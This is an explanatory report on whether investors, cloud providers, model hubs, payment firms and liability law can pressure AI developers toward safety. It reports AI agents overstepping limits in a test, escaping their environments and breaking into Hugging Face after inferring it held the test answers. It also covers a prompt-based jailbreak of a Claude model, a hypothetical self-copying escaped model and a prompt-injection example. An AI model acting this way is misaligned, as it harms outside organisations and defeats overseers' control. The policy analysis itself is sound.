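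Investors may even have paid more because they thought Anthropic was careful. Before the prospectus came out, the research firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic a governance score of 8.0, but said the prospectus could change the score to between 5.5 and 8.5. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to consider the public good could instead make some investors value the company less.

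The best way to choose between these explanations would be to compare Anthropic with a similar company that has a worse safety record. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised about $86 billion in June at a valuation of around $1.75 trillion, a month before xAI got an F in the AI Safety Index. But SpaceX's investors were also buying a rocket business, so we can infer little from the comparison about how they valued AI safety.

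Even a small discount could give a developer a strong incentive to reduce risk. If Anthropic cut that 5% chance of an incident to 3%, its value would rise by about $15 billion, which would pay for a lot of safety work. But investors would have to see that the risk had fallen, and the prospectus contains little that would show them. It describes safety work as "resource-intensive" without stating how much Anthropic spends on it. Anthropic has said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

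### Who controls Anthropic?

Shareholders who dislike a company's decisions can usually vote against its directors. At Anthropic, the founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. If every other shareholder voted for an outside safety audit and the founders opposed it, the proposal would fail with 49.9% of the vote. Public shareholders have no real say in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

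Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power than the company's investors do. It elects directors who will make up a majority of the board, and its shares carry no right to profits, so it gains nothing from a higher share price. But the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and expects it to run Anthropic only after enough founders have left.

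Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against the public good. This helps protect directors who give up profit for safety. It does much less for outsiders, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. At a listed company, those suing generally need to own at least $2 million of shares together.

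These arrangements protect the founders from investors who want more caution and from those who want less. Hindustan Times reports that Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Whether this independence makes the company safer depends on the founders' judgement. The share price can still influence them through their personal wealth. Amodei's net worth was $22.7 billion after the first day of trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, so a 10% fall could cost him about $2 billion on paper. The founders have promised to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy, which weakens this incentive.

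Shareholders have had more influence at companies without a controlling founder. In 2024 the American union federation AFL-CIO asked Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI, and its proposals won about 37% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix. Neither passed, but managers find it hard to ignore such large minorities. However, the proposals concerned the companies' use of AI, not catastrophic risks from frontier models.

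Many shareholders don't choose individual companies. Axios expects most institutions to buy the large AI companies more or less as a group, as index funds do. An index fund can vote its shares, but it can't sell them to punish a developer for breaking a safety promise.

### Do share prices fall after AI incidents?

Event studies test this by comparing a share's return around an incident with the return expected from the wider market's movement. If the market rises by 1% and a share that normally moves with it falls by 4%, the abnormal return is −5%.

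*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents at five American financial firms. That would be a severe penalty, but we can't conclude much from five firms. If one fell by 90% and the other four by about 4% each, the average would be nearly the same. The result also may not apply to AI developers, because a company selling AI models may not depend on customers' trust as banks do.

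Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, compared how shares in companies with high and low scores for managing environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks performed after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Over the next two weeks, the low-scoring companies' shares did 4 percentage points worse, even after allowing for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The difference came mostly from scores on social issues, especially data privacy and security. Option prices also showed that investors had become more worried about large losses.

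This is good evidence that investors noticed a new risk, but it concerns companies that might suffer from AI rather than the developers that create the risk. A company can also manage customer data well without doing anything to prevent a catastrophe.

Developers' share prices seem to respond more to business news and regulation. Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, looked for events that shook major American AI companies but not the rest of the market. The events she found were acquisitions, new and updated products, and AI regulations and policies. Her data end before the break-ins of 2026, which were much more serious than earlier incidents.

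Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares when its models broke into other companies, so researchers cannot run an ordinary event study of those incidents. Prediction markets offer a rough substitute. Mowshowitz says they implied that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% after it reported its third-quarter revenue. Researchers could make the same comparison for the day Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, although such markets can be thinly traded and other news can easily move their prices.

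### What do companies tell their investors?

Listed American companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested what this rule covers by comparing 1,901 AI incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after each incident. Claude models sorted the incidents and filings by type of risk, and a human coder checked samples.

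In the filings, the companies mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The omissions may be legal, because a harm to society might cost a company too little to matter to investors.

Disclosure has improved. Companies had failed to mention the relevant type of risk for 68% of incidents in 2022, compared with 26% in the first half of 2026. But only about 1% of all the incidents led a company to add details of the technology, product or harm to an existing warning. A general warning that AI may make mistakes doesn't help an investor decide which developer is more careful.

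Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that type of risk. If the same is true of Anthropic, its 93 pages of risk disclosures could protect its share price as well as help its lawyers.

Reporting actual results may do more to change behaviour. The same paper cites a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Investors can compare injury rates across mines. The closest equivalent for AI would be a count of serious incidents or failed safety tests, measured the same way by every developer.

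### Pressure to move faster

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company said it made the change because the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

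This is an argument about competition between developers, and there is no direct evidence that investors asked for the change. But investors didn't abandon Anthropic afterwards. It had raised money at a valuation of $380 billion earlier that month, and by November it was worth about four times as much. Its revenue had also grown greatly, so investors may have wanted the shares even if they disliked the change.

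Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to build better AI, and that it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. CBS News reports that the prospectus also acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them properly.

Anthropic's spending commitments add to this pressure. It owes $70 billion over the next 12 months, so if it delayed an important model by three months, it would still owe about $17.5 billion on average while it waited for the new revenue. But the share sale makes a delay easier to afford. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic had around $96 billion in cash, and the listing and a private sale of shares brought in roughly $100 billion more. It could therefore meet those commitments for a year without asking investors for more money.

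OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. The next day, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. If both reports are right, OpenAI apparently didn't expect the delay to put investors off. But investors may not accept that valuation, and the company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

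OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing until 2027, and its reasons are less clear. In September Altman told reporters that the company had work to do on safety and alignment, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that he also called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Later that month he said OpenAI wouldn't rush to list until it could make "confident safety decisions".

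But OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Altman was holding out for a valuation of at least $1 trillion. His advisers were worried about volatile markets and the fall in SpaceX's shares after its listing. Safety probably wasn't the original reason to wait, though it may have become a further one by September.

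Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, fell 13% in a day when the June report raised the prospect of a later listing, which suggests that SoftBank's investors wanted OpenAI to list sooner. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, so it will have to keep raising money privately, as Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) points out. While it stays private, OpenAI doesn't have to report constantly to public shareholders, and outsiders will have to wait longer for a prospectus to compare with Anthropic's.

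## Can cloud providers and model hubs cut developers off?

A cloud provider rents out the computers that many developers need to train a model and run it for customers. A model hub is a website where developers publish models for others to download. Either can cut off a developer much faster than a lawsuit could. But no major cloud provider or hub appears to have publicly refused a frontier developer for ignoring a voluntary safety standard. Past refusals were over violent posts, surveillance, sexual images and distrust of a business partner.

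### What cloud contracts allow

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, bans six kinds of use in its acceptable-use policy (AWS, 2021): crime and fraud, violating other people's rights, encouraging violence or other serious harm, child sexual exploitation, breaching the security of computer systems, and spam. AWS can investigate suspected violations and remove the content involved. The policy doesn't require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities or publish a safety framework.

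The ban on security breaches could still matter to a careless developer. If agents running on AWS broke into another company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AWS could probably treat that as a violation regardless of the developer's own safety policy, but only after the break-in had happened.

AWS (2025) has a separate policy for the AI services it sells, including other developers' models. It forbids customers to use these services for deliberate disinformation, to get around safety filters, or to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation. A customer that uses AI to help decide who gets a job or medical treatment must assess the risks, test the system and keep people involved. AWS can ask for information about whether the customer complies. These requirements mostly apply to businesses that use a model. They probably don't cover a developer that only rents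 chips to train a new one.

Under its service terms, AWS notifies the customer if it finds prohibited content, and can remove the content or suspend the service after two business days. A customer can delete an illegal file in that time but can't carry out months of missing safety tests, so a provider that wanted to enforce a safety standard would need a different procedure.

### What a provider can see

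*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers help governments oversee frontier AI. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, check what their largest customers are doing, and cut off those that break the rules. Banks already do something similar when they verify customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Most of the proposal depends on legislation, but it also suggests that providers could add safety conditions to their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government.

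Providers already collect much of the information they would need, mainly for billing and maintenance.

| Information | Example | What it could reveal | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Number of chips rented, and for how long | The most computing power the customer could have used | Very difficult or impossible |
| Data about the whole cluster | Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the customer is probably training or running a model | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
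| Data about each machine | How hard its chips are working | The same, in more detail | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| The work itself | Code and training data | Which model the customer is training, and how | Providers don't normally inspect this |

A cloud provider can sometimes rule out a large training run from billing records alone. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At full speed, they would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. A 2023 executive order required American developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so this developer couldn't have crossed the threshold on those chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a provider could put a similar threshold in its contracts.

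It is harder to tell what a customer is using the chips for. Heim and colleagues cite software that could distinguish AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Researchers mostly tested such tools on workloads they ran themselves, and real customers' workloads would be more varied. If a provider hosts 1,000 large workloads and 10 are frontier training runs, even software that is wrong only 5% of the time would catch nine or ten of those runs but also wrongly flag about 50 other workloads.

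Customers could also split their training among several providers, much as money launderers break up large payments. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form so that someone can add the pieces together. Developers now put more computing power into reinforcement learning. This mixes training a model with running it, so it may be harder to recognise than the steady, one-off training runs the paper mainly considers.

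A provider can't tell whether a developer ran a particular safety test without seeing its code and data, and this is the biggest gap for a safety standard. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses secure hardware to prove facts about a computation without revealing the rest, will eventually close it. Providers also can't enforce a rule precisely. They can easily close an account, but they can't generally block one dangerous model without looking at what the customer is running.

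A provider could avoid much of this difficulty by asking for an outside audit before renting out a very large cluster, because it would then only have to read the auditor's conclusions. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the 10,000 chips above for 100 days would cost $48 million. The most basic level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs up to $600,000, or little more than 1% of that.

Providers see more when they sell access to a finished model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes software that checks users' prompts and the model's answers for harmful content, without human review. The software can catch users who misuse a model, but it isn't designed to check whether the developer skipped a safety test.

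### The provider as investor and rival

A provider that cuts off a frontier developer may lose one of its biggest customers and reduce the value of its own investment. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in Anthropic. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025. A few months later, Microsoft reported that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion that commercial customers had agreed to pay it in future, or about $280 billion. Microsoft is very unlikely to risk that much revenue over a missed safety test.

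The big cloud providers also compete with the developers they supply. Google sells its Gemini models, Amazon has its own Nova models, and Microsoft listed OpenAI among its competitors in its 2024 annual report. A provider might therefore be too lenient with a developer to protect its investment in that developer, or too harsh to help its own models. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which. Google can also train its models in its own data centres, so no outside cloud provider can cut it off.

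Amazon faced this conflict in June 2026, when its researchers reportedly got around some of the safeguards on Fable 5, a new Claude model. They used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns with senior officials, according to The Standard's *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says*. The government then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor security flaws, which other public models could also find.

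Amazon's stake in Anthropic evidently didn't stop Amazon from reporting a problem, although the government may have asked for its opinion. The press reports don't mention any threat by AWS to stop selling Anthropic's models or renting it computers. In Bliss and Flannery's terms, Amazon did the monitoring and the government exerted the influence.

### Three refusals on other grounds

In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS suspended Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, and the site went offline. AWS had warned Parler several times about its users' posts, and Parler had a backlog of about 26,000 posts that it admitted might encourage violence.

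Parler sued, pointing out that its contract required 30 days' notice before termination. The judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, because the contract also let AWS suspend a customer immediately for a violation. *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post by lawyers on Eric Goldman's blog, says that such terms are standard. A cloud provider that added a safety standard to its contracts could therefore probably enforce it quickly.

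However, Parler survived. By the day of the ruling, it had a bare-bones website on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*), and it relaunched with another host in February.

Microsoft was slower to refuse service in 2025. On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

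Microsoft did this without looking at the customer's data. Smith, Microsoft's president, explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company searched its own accounts, documents and messages, and found evidence about the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. He also thanks the Guardian, whose sources knew things that Microsoft couldn't find out because of its privacy promises. A provider enforcing an AI safety standard would probably also depend on journalists, whistleblowers and auditors.

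The unit had seven weeks between the article and the cut-off to prepare. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, it appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use AWS instead. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, cites Israeli officials who said the unit had backed up the data and the military's capabilities had not suffered, though they had an obvious reason to play down the damage. Berger also warns that if companies often cut off access, security agencies may stop relying on private providers, especially foreign ones.

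OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX involved a supplier of models rather than computers. In August 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool that offered OpenAI's models to programmers, for $60 billion. Later that month OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access on 12 November because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that other businesses owned by Elon Musk had broken their contracts, and that OpenAI needed to be sure customers would use its forthcoming Astra model within its terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor was sold.

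OpenAI had commercial reasons too. It sells its own coding tool, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the decision as using access to models to compete. IDC points out that programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by buying access directly.

The refusal never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that gives the tool, now called Grok Build, access to OpenAI's latest models. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how people can use the models and their output. The threat may have worked, but neither company has published the terms, and both may have had other reasons to settle. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays suggestions that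 OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI, though it notes that they are unconfirmed.

A frontier developer would find it much harder than Parler did to replace its provider, since few companies have tens of thousands of suitable chips to spare. Developers can protect themselves by using several providers, as Anthropic does. Anthropic reportedly pays one of them, SpaceX, $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX owns xAI, which got an F in the AI Safety Index, so it is unlikely to enforce safety standards.

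### What model hubs control

Hugging Face is the largest hub for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It holds more than 3 million models, according to its buyer, NVIDIA. Hugging Face bans material such as malware, sexual content involving children, and sexual images of people who haven't consented. Users can report a model, and the company can ask whoever uploaded it to make changes, restrict access or take it down.

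Developers can also "gate" a model by requiring people to share their contact details and accept the developer's conditions before downloading it. The developer chooses whether to approve requests automatically or one at a time. Gating helps a careful developer keep some track of who has its model, but a careless one can approve every request automatically or not gate the model at all.

Hugging Face has removed or restricted models. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. The next year, someone leaked Meta's first Llama model about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies, including Hugging Face, but it couldn't retrieve the copies on people's computers.

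Copying a model is easy. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a fast home connection can download that in under 20 minutes. After the AI company Runway deleted the popular image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in 2024, other users put copies on the same hub. Removal probably still deters some casual users, but someone planning a serious attack will look for another copy.

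A hub therefore has the most power before it publishes a model, yet no major hub appears to require a safety evaluation at that point. Hugging Face scans files for malicious code and encourages developers to write model cards. A hub could require a basic outside audit only for the few models that took the most computing power to train, and ask for evidence about fine-tuned versions only when their makers had removed safeguards. Auditing every model would be far too expensive, since 3 million audits at $300,000 each would cost $900 billion, and most uploads are small models or variations on existing ones.

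Nvidia's agreement in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion makes such a requirement less likely. In a filing to investors, Nvidia committed to letting developers continue to upload and download models of their choosing, in line with Hugging Face's existing practices (Artificial Studio, 2026). Hugging Face could keep its current bans under this commitment, but a new safety test for the most capable models might appear to break it.

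Nvidia also makes money when people run open-weight models, because many people run them on Nvidia's chips. It has published more than 800 repositories (collections of files such as models and datasets) on Hugging Face, more than any other organisation, according to a chart in StorageReview's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.93B*. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that owning the hub will also let Nvidia see which models are becoming popular. If the hub later removed a competitor's model on safety grounds, the competitor could reasonably ask whether safety was the real reason.

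### Card processors and app stores

Companies that control payments have had more success in changing what a hub publishes. Civitai is a hub for image-generating models, many of which users had made to imitate particular people. In May 2025, Civitai's card processor dropped it because of AI-generated sexual content on the site. The same month, Civitai banned models and images that depict real people. It said the processors it hoped to switch to required the ban, and it also cited new laws against deepfakes.

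This is a much clearer case of influence than anything the cloud providers have achieved. Civitai needed card payments to fund the site, and other processors wanted similar restrictions. But in July the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 models of real people on Hugging Face, where users had saved them after Civitai's ban.

Apple's removal of Parler's app in January 2021 also changed Parler's conduct. Apple let the app back in that spring, after Parler agreed to filter out more hateful posts. However, Parler hid some of those posts only in its iPhone app, the part of the service that Apple controlled, and people could still read them on its website.

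Five years later, the app stores were less forceful in public with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok to undress women in photographs, and some of the images sexualised children. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until xAI fixed the problem, but both apps stayed.

xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Apple and Google may have pressed for this in private. But Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok by then, and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation, so xAI had plenty of other reasons to act.

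The pressure on Civitai worked partly because a card processor can recognise a sexual image of a celebrity without expert help. It would need an expert to judge whether a developer's tests for biological weapons were good enough. Civitai was also a tiny customer. Dropping OpenAI would cost a processor far more, and OpenAI could still invoice large businesses, which can pay by bank transfer.

App stores have less power over AI developers than Apple's treatment of Parler suggests. People can use a chatbot through a web browser, and businesses mostly connect to models directly. Google, which runs the Play Store, also competes with every other frontier developer.

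### The problem with acting together

If AWS alone refused a developer, the developer could move to Microsoft or Google, and AWS would lose the contract. A joint refusal would be much more effective, since the three companies have roughly 60% of the global cloud market. But competition law makes it risky for them to agree to refuse a developer together.

In the United States, a company is generally free to choose its customers, but the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Parler claimed that AWS had cut it off to help Twitter, a rival social network. The judge found no evidence that the two companies had acted together, which defeated that part of the case. A written pact between cloud providers would give a developer the evidence of joint action that Parler lacked.

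Good intentions may not be enough to make such a pact legal. In the 1930s a group of American dressmakers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. They argued that they were protecting themselves from theft, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941. In 1978 the Court also rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had claimed that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

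Cloud providers would have a better argument if they agreed only on a minimum safety standard that any developer could meet. In a 1985 case about a purchasing cooperative that expelled a member, the Supreme Court said that a group's joint refusal to deal with a firm is not always automatically illegal. Courts should consider, among other things, whether the group has market power and whether it controls something the excluded firm needs to compete. Both factors would probably count against the three largest cloud providers, especially since they compete with the developers they would exclude.

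A fair procedure would also help. The New York Stock Exchange once ordered its members to cut their telephone and wire connections to a Dallas securities dealer, without telling him why or letting him respond. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled for the dealer, largely because of that secrecy. A developer accused of breaking a safety standard would need to see the evidence and have a chance to answer it.

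EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring enough benefits. The companies must show that consumers get a fair share of the benefits, that the restrictions are necessary, and that the agreement doesn't eliminate competition. A narrow agreement based on independent audits might qualify, but the companies would have to judge this for themselves and could face fines if they were wrong.

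Even a company that acts alone can expect accusations of collusion if it partners with a rival of the developer it cuts off. In August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming they had conspired to favour ChatGPT over Grok on iPhones. If Apple had removed Grok five months later, xAI could have cited the removal as further evidence.

Cloud providers could reduce the legal risk by each deciding separately whether to require the same published audit. But each would have to be willing to lose the developer's business to a provider that didn't require one.

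## Does commercial pressure protect people who are not customers?

The main objection to relying on commercial pressure for AI safety goes like this:

1. Customers, lenders and other counterparties press a developer to protect them from their own losses.
2. The worst harms from AI would fall mostly on people who have no contract with the developer.
3. So counterparties will press too little for safeguards against those harms.

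Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $100 million a year and prevents expected annual losses of $20 million to its customers and $500 million to everyone else. Customers will pay at most $20 million for it, so the developer would lose at least $80 million a year by adding it. But society would gain $420 million a year, because the safeguard would prevent $520 million of expected losses for $100 million.

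The argument leaves out the fact that other people's losses can cost the developer money through lawsuits, damage to the whole industry's reputation, or customers who care about strangers. In the example, the developer needs another $80 million a year, or 16% of the $500 million, before the safeguard pays for itself.

### Lenders and the cost of a banking crisis

Banks create the same problem. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of failing this year, and its failure would cost its lenders $2 billion and other people $10 billion. Those other people include businesses that lose their credit and savers at banks caught up in the panic. The lenders will charge the bank for their own expected loss of $20 million. Nobody charges it for the $100 million expected loss to everyone else, and a lender that tried to would lose the bank's business to a competitor.

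Lenders who expect a government rescue may not charge even for the risk of their own losses, and bondholders seem not to have charged for it after the rescue of Continental Illinois.

Governments have never relied on banks' lenders alone to limit the wider cost of bank failures. From 1865 to 1932, American law made bank shareholders doubly liable, so if a bank failed they could lose their investment and owe more on top (Carney 1998, *Limited Liability*). Deposit insurance and close supervision replaced that rule.

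### Lenders choose their risks, but victims don't

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman explained why a company's lenders can protect themselves but its tort victims can't. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue without having a contract. A lender can study the company's assets before making a loan, and ask for more interest if the loan looks risky. People the company injures don't have that chance. Hansmann and Kraakman describe them as involuntary creditors, because the company ends up owing them money that they never agreed to lend.

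In doubtful cases, they suggest asking whether the victim could have judged the risk beforehand and declined to deal with the company. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its payments could have done both. A vulnerable person who harms himself after long conversations with a chatbot probably couldn't, even though he had an account and accepted the terms of service. Some customers therefore need the same protection as people who are not customers. Hadfield and Freedman report in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that plaintiffs are already suing developers over self-harm that chatbots facilitated.

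Carney points out that when creditors push a company to take fewer risks, its potential tort victims may benefit too. But this depends on the company having creditors with something to lose, and Anthropic's debt was only about 0.4% of its value when it listed. Its customers have more influence, and they mostly want a product that works.

### Which harms fall on customers?

| Harm | Who loses most | How hard customers are likely to press |
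|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and faulty code | The customer | Hard |
| Outages | The customer | Hard |
| Leaks of customer data | The customer and the people in its records | Fairly hard |
| Cyberattacks by someone using the model | The target and the target's own clients | A little, if they fear becoming targets |
| Help with a biological weapon | The public | Very little |
| Loss of control of a model | Whoever owns the systems it enters, and possibly the public | Somewhat, if it works inside their own networks |

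Severe harm can also fall on customers. One of Trout's examples is a coding agent that introduces a bug into a major technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. The platform's owner bought the agent and would suffer badly, so it has a strong reason to demand thorough testing. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, so it can't show whether the owner would demand enough. The second step of the argument is therefore too broad if it is meant to cover every catastrophe, though it fits biological weapons well.

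A hijacked AI agent can harm both customers and other people. Suppose a company's agent reads a web page on which an attacker has hidden instructions. The agent might send the company's files to the attacker or email malware to the company's suppliers. The same defence prevents both. Customers will pay for that defence if it costs $30 million a year and saves them $50 million. If it also saves other people $150 million, those people get that protection free.

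However, customers will pay for extra protection only if it saves them more than it costs. They wouldn't buy a second layer of defence that cost another $30 million and saved them only $10 million more, even if it would save other people $100 million.

### Who bore the cost of the July break-in?

Trout's 2025 paper also describes a hypothetical model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, which was a smaller accident of this kind.

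Customers could have done very little to prevent the incident. The model mainly responsible was used only inside OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release that model. It had also left off the safeguards it uses in public products, because it wanted to measure what its models could do in a cyberattack. Customers who checked the safeguards on the products they were buying would not have learned about this test.

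Hugging Face was an involuntary creditor by Hansmann and Kraakman's criterion. The agents chose it because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test, so it couldn't have protected itself by refusing to do business with OpenAI.

Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion, stopped it and began reconstructing what had happened before OpenAI's team got in touch. The agents also used accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read what was in the other two. To reach the internet, they had exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program made by another company, which then had to deal with it.

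OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and accepted slower research while it tightened its controls. It helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to a programme for cyber defenders. But OpenAI didn't mention paying Hugging Face or the owners of the four accounts.

The companies may have settled privately. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, which suggests he wasn't planning to sue. But Hugging Face is a technology company with a capable security team, and it has reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. A small business would have found the same attack much harder to deal with.

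OpenAI isn't the only developer whose tests have harmed outsiders. Anthropic disclosed that summer that its models had also broken into other organisations. Members of the public would be in a weaker position than any of these organisations. If an agent copied patients' records from a government health portal, the patients might never learn which developer was responsible. If a million patients each lost $50 worth of time dealing with the consequences, the total loss would be $50 million, but hardly any of them would think $50 was worth suing over.

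### Can victims make the developer pay?

Liability can make a developer pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle a copyright dispute with authors, who could sue whether or not they used its products. But the authors could identify their own books and Anthropic could afford to pay, which may not be true in other cases.

Victims of an AI cyberattack may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and the following week OpenAI publicly identified its own models, which a criminal running the agents would not have done. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI itself only found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

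Biological misuse could be even harder to trace. An attacker might use two companies' models, a textbook and help from a trained friend. The victims would have to show that one developer's model made a difference, and that the developer should pay for somebody else's crime.

Victims usually also have to prove that the developer was careless. In the Hugging Face break-in, the evidence against OpenAI is unusually good. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the break-in.

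Both articles drew on a technical report that OpenAI chose to publish. The outside investigators can't tell us much about what happened earlier, because OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A court could order OpenAI to hand over more documents, but a victim would first have to pay lawyers. And if victims start using such reports in court, the next developer's lawyers may advise it to publish less.

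Liability may also fail to prevent some accidents. Carney cites an argument that the threat of a lawsuit can't deter harm that a company couldn't have foreseen. Saying it couldn't have foreseen the harm would be a weak defence for OpenAI after two months of warning signs, but the argument might apply to the first accident of a new kind.

The effects of these obstacles multiply. The table uses invented percentages to show how much of the outsiders' $500 million loss the developer would bear in the earlier example of the $100 million safeguard.

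| Share of losses that victims can trace to the developer | Share of those claims that succeed | Share of awards the developer can pay | Expected payments avoided | Total with $20 million from customers | Worth $100 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 60% | $60 million | $80 million | No |
| 50% | 40% | 100% | $100 million | $120 million | Yes |
| 20% | 40% | 100% | $40 million | $60 million | No |

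Imperfect courts can still give the developer enough reason to add the safeguard, as in the middle row, where victims recover only a fifth of their losses. The top row differs only because the developer can't pay in full.

### When the developer can't pay

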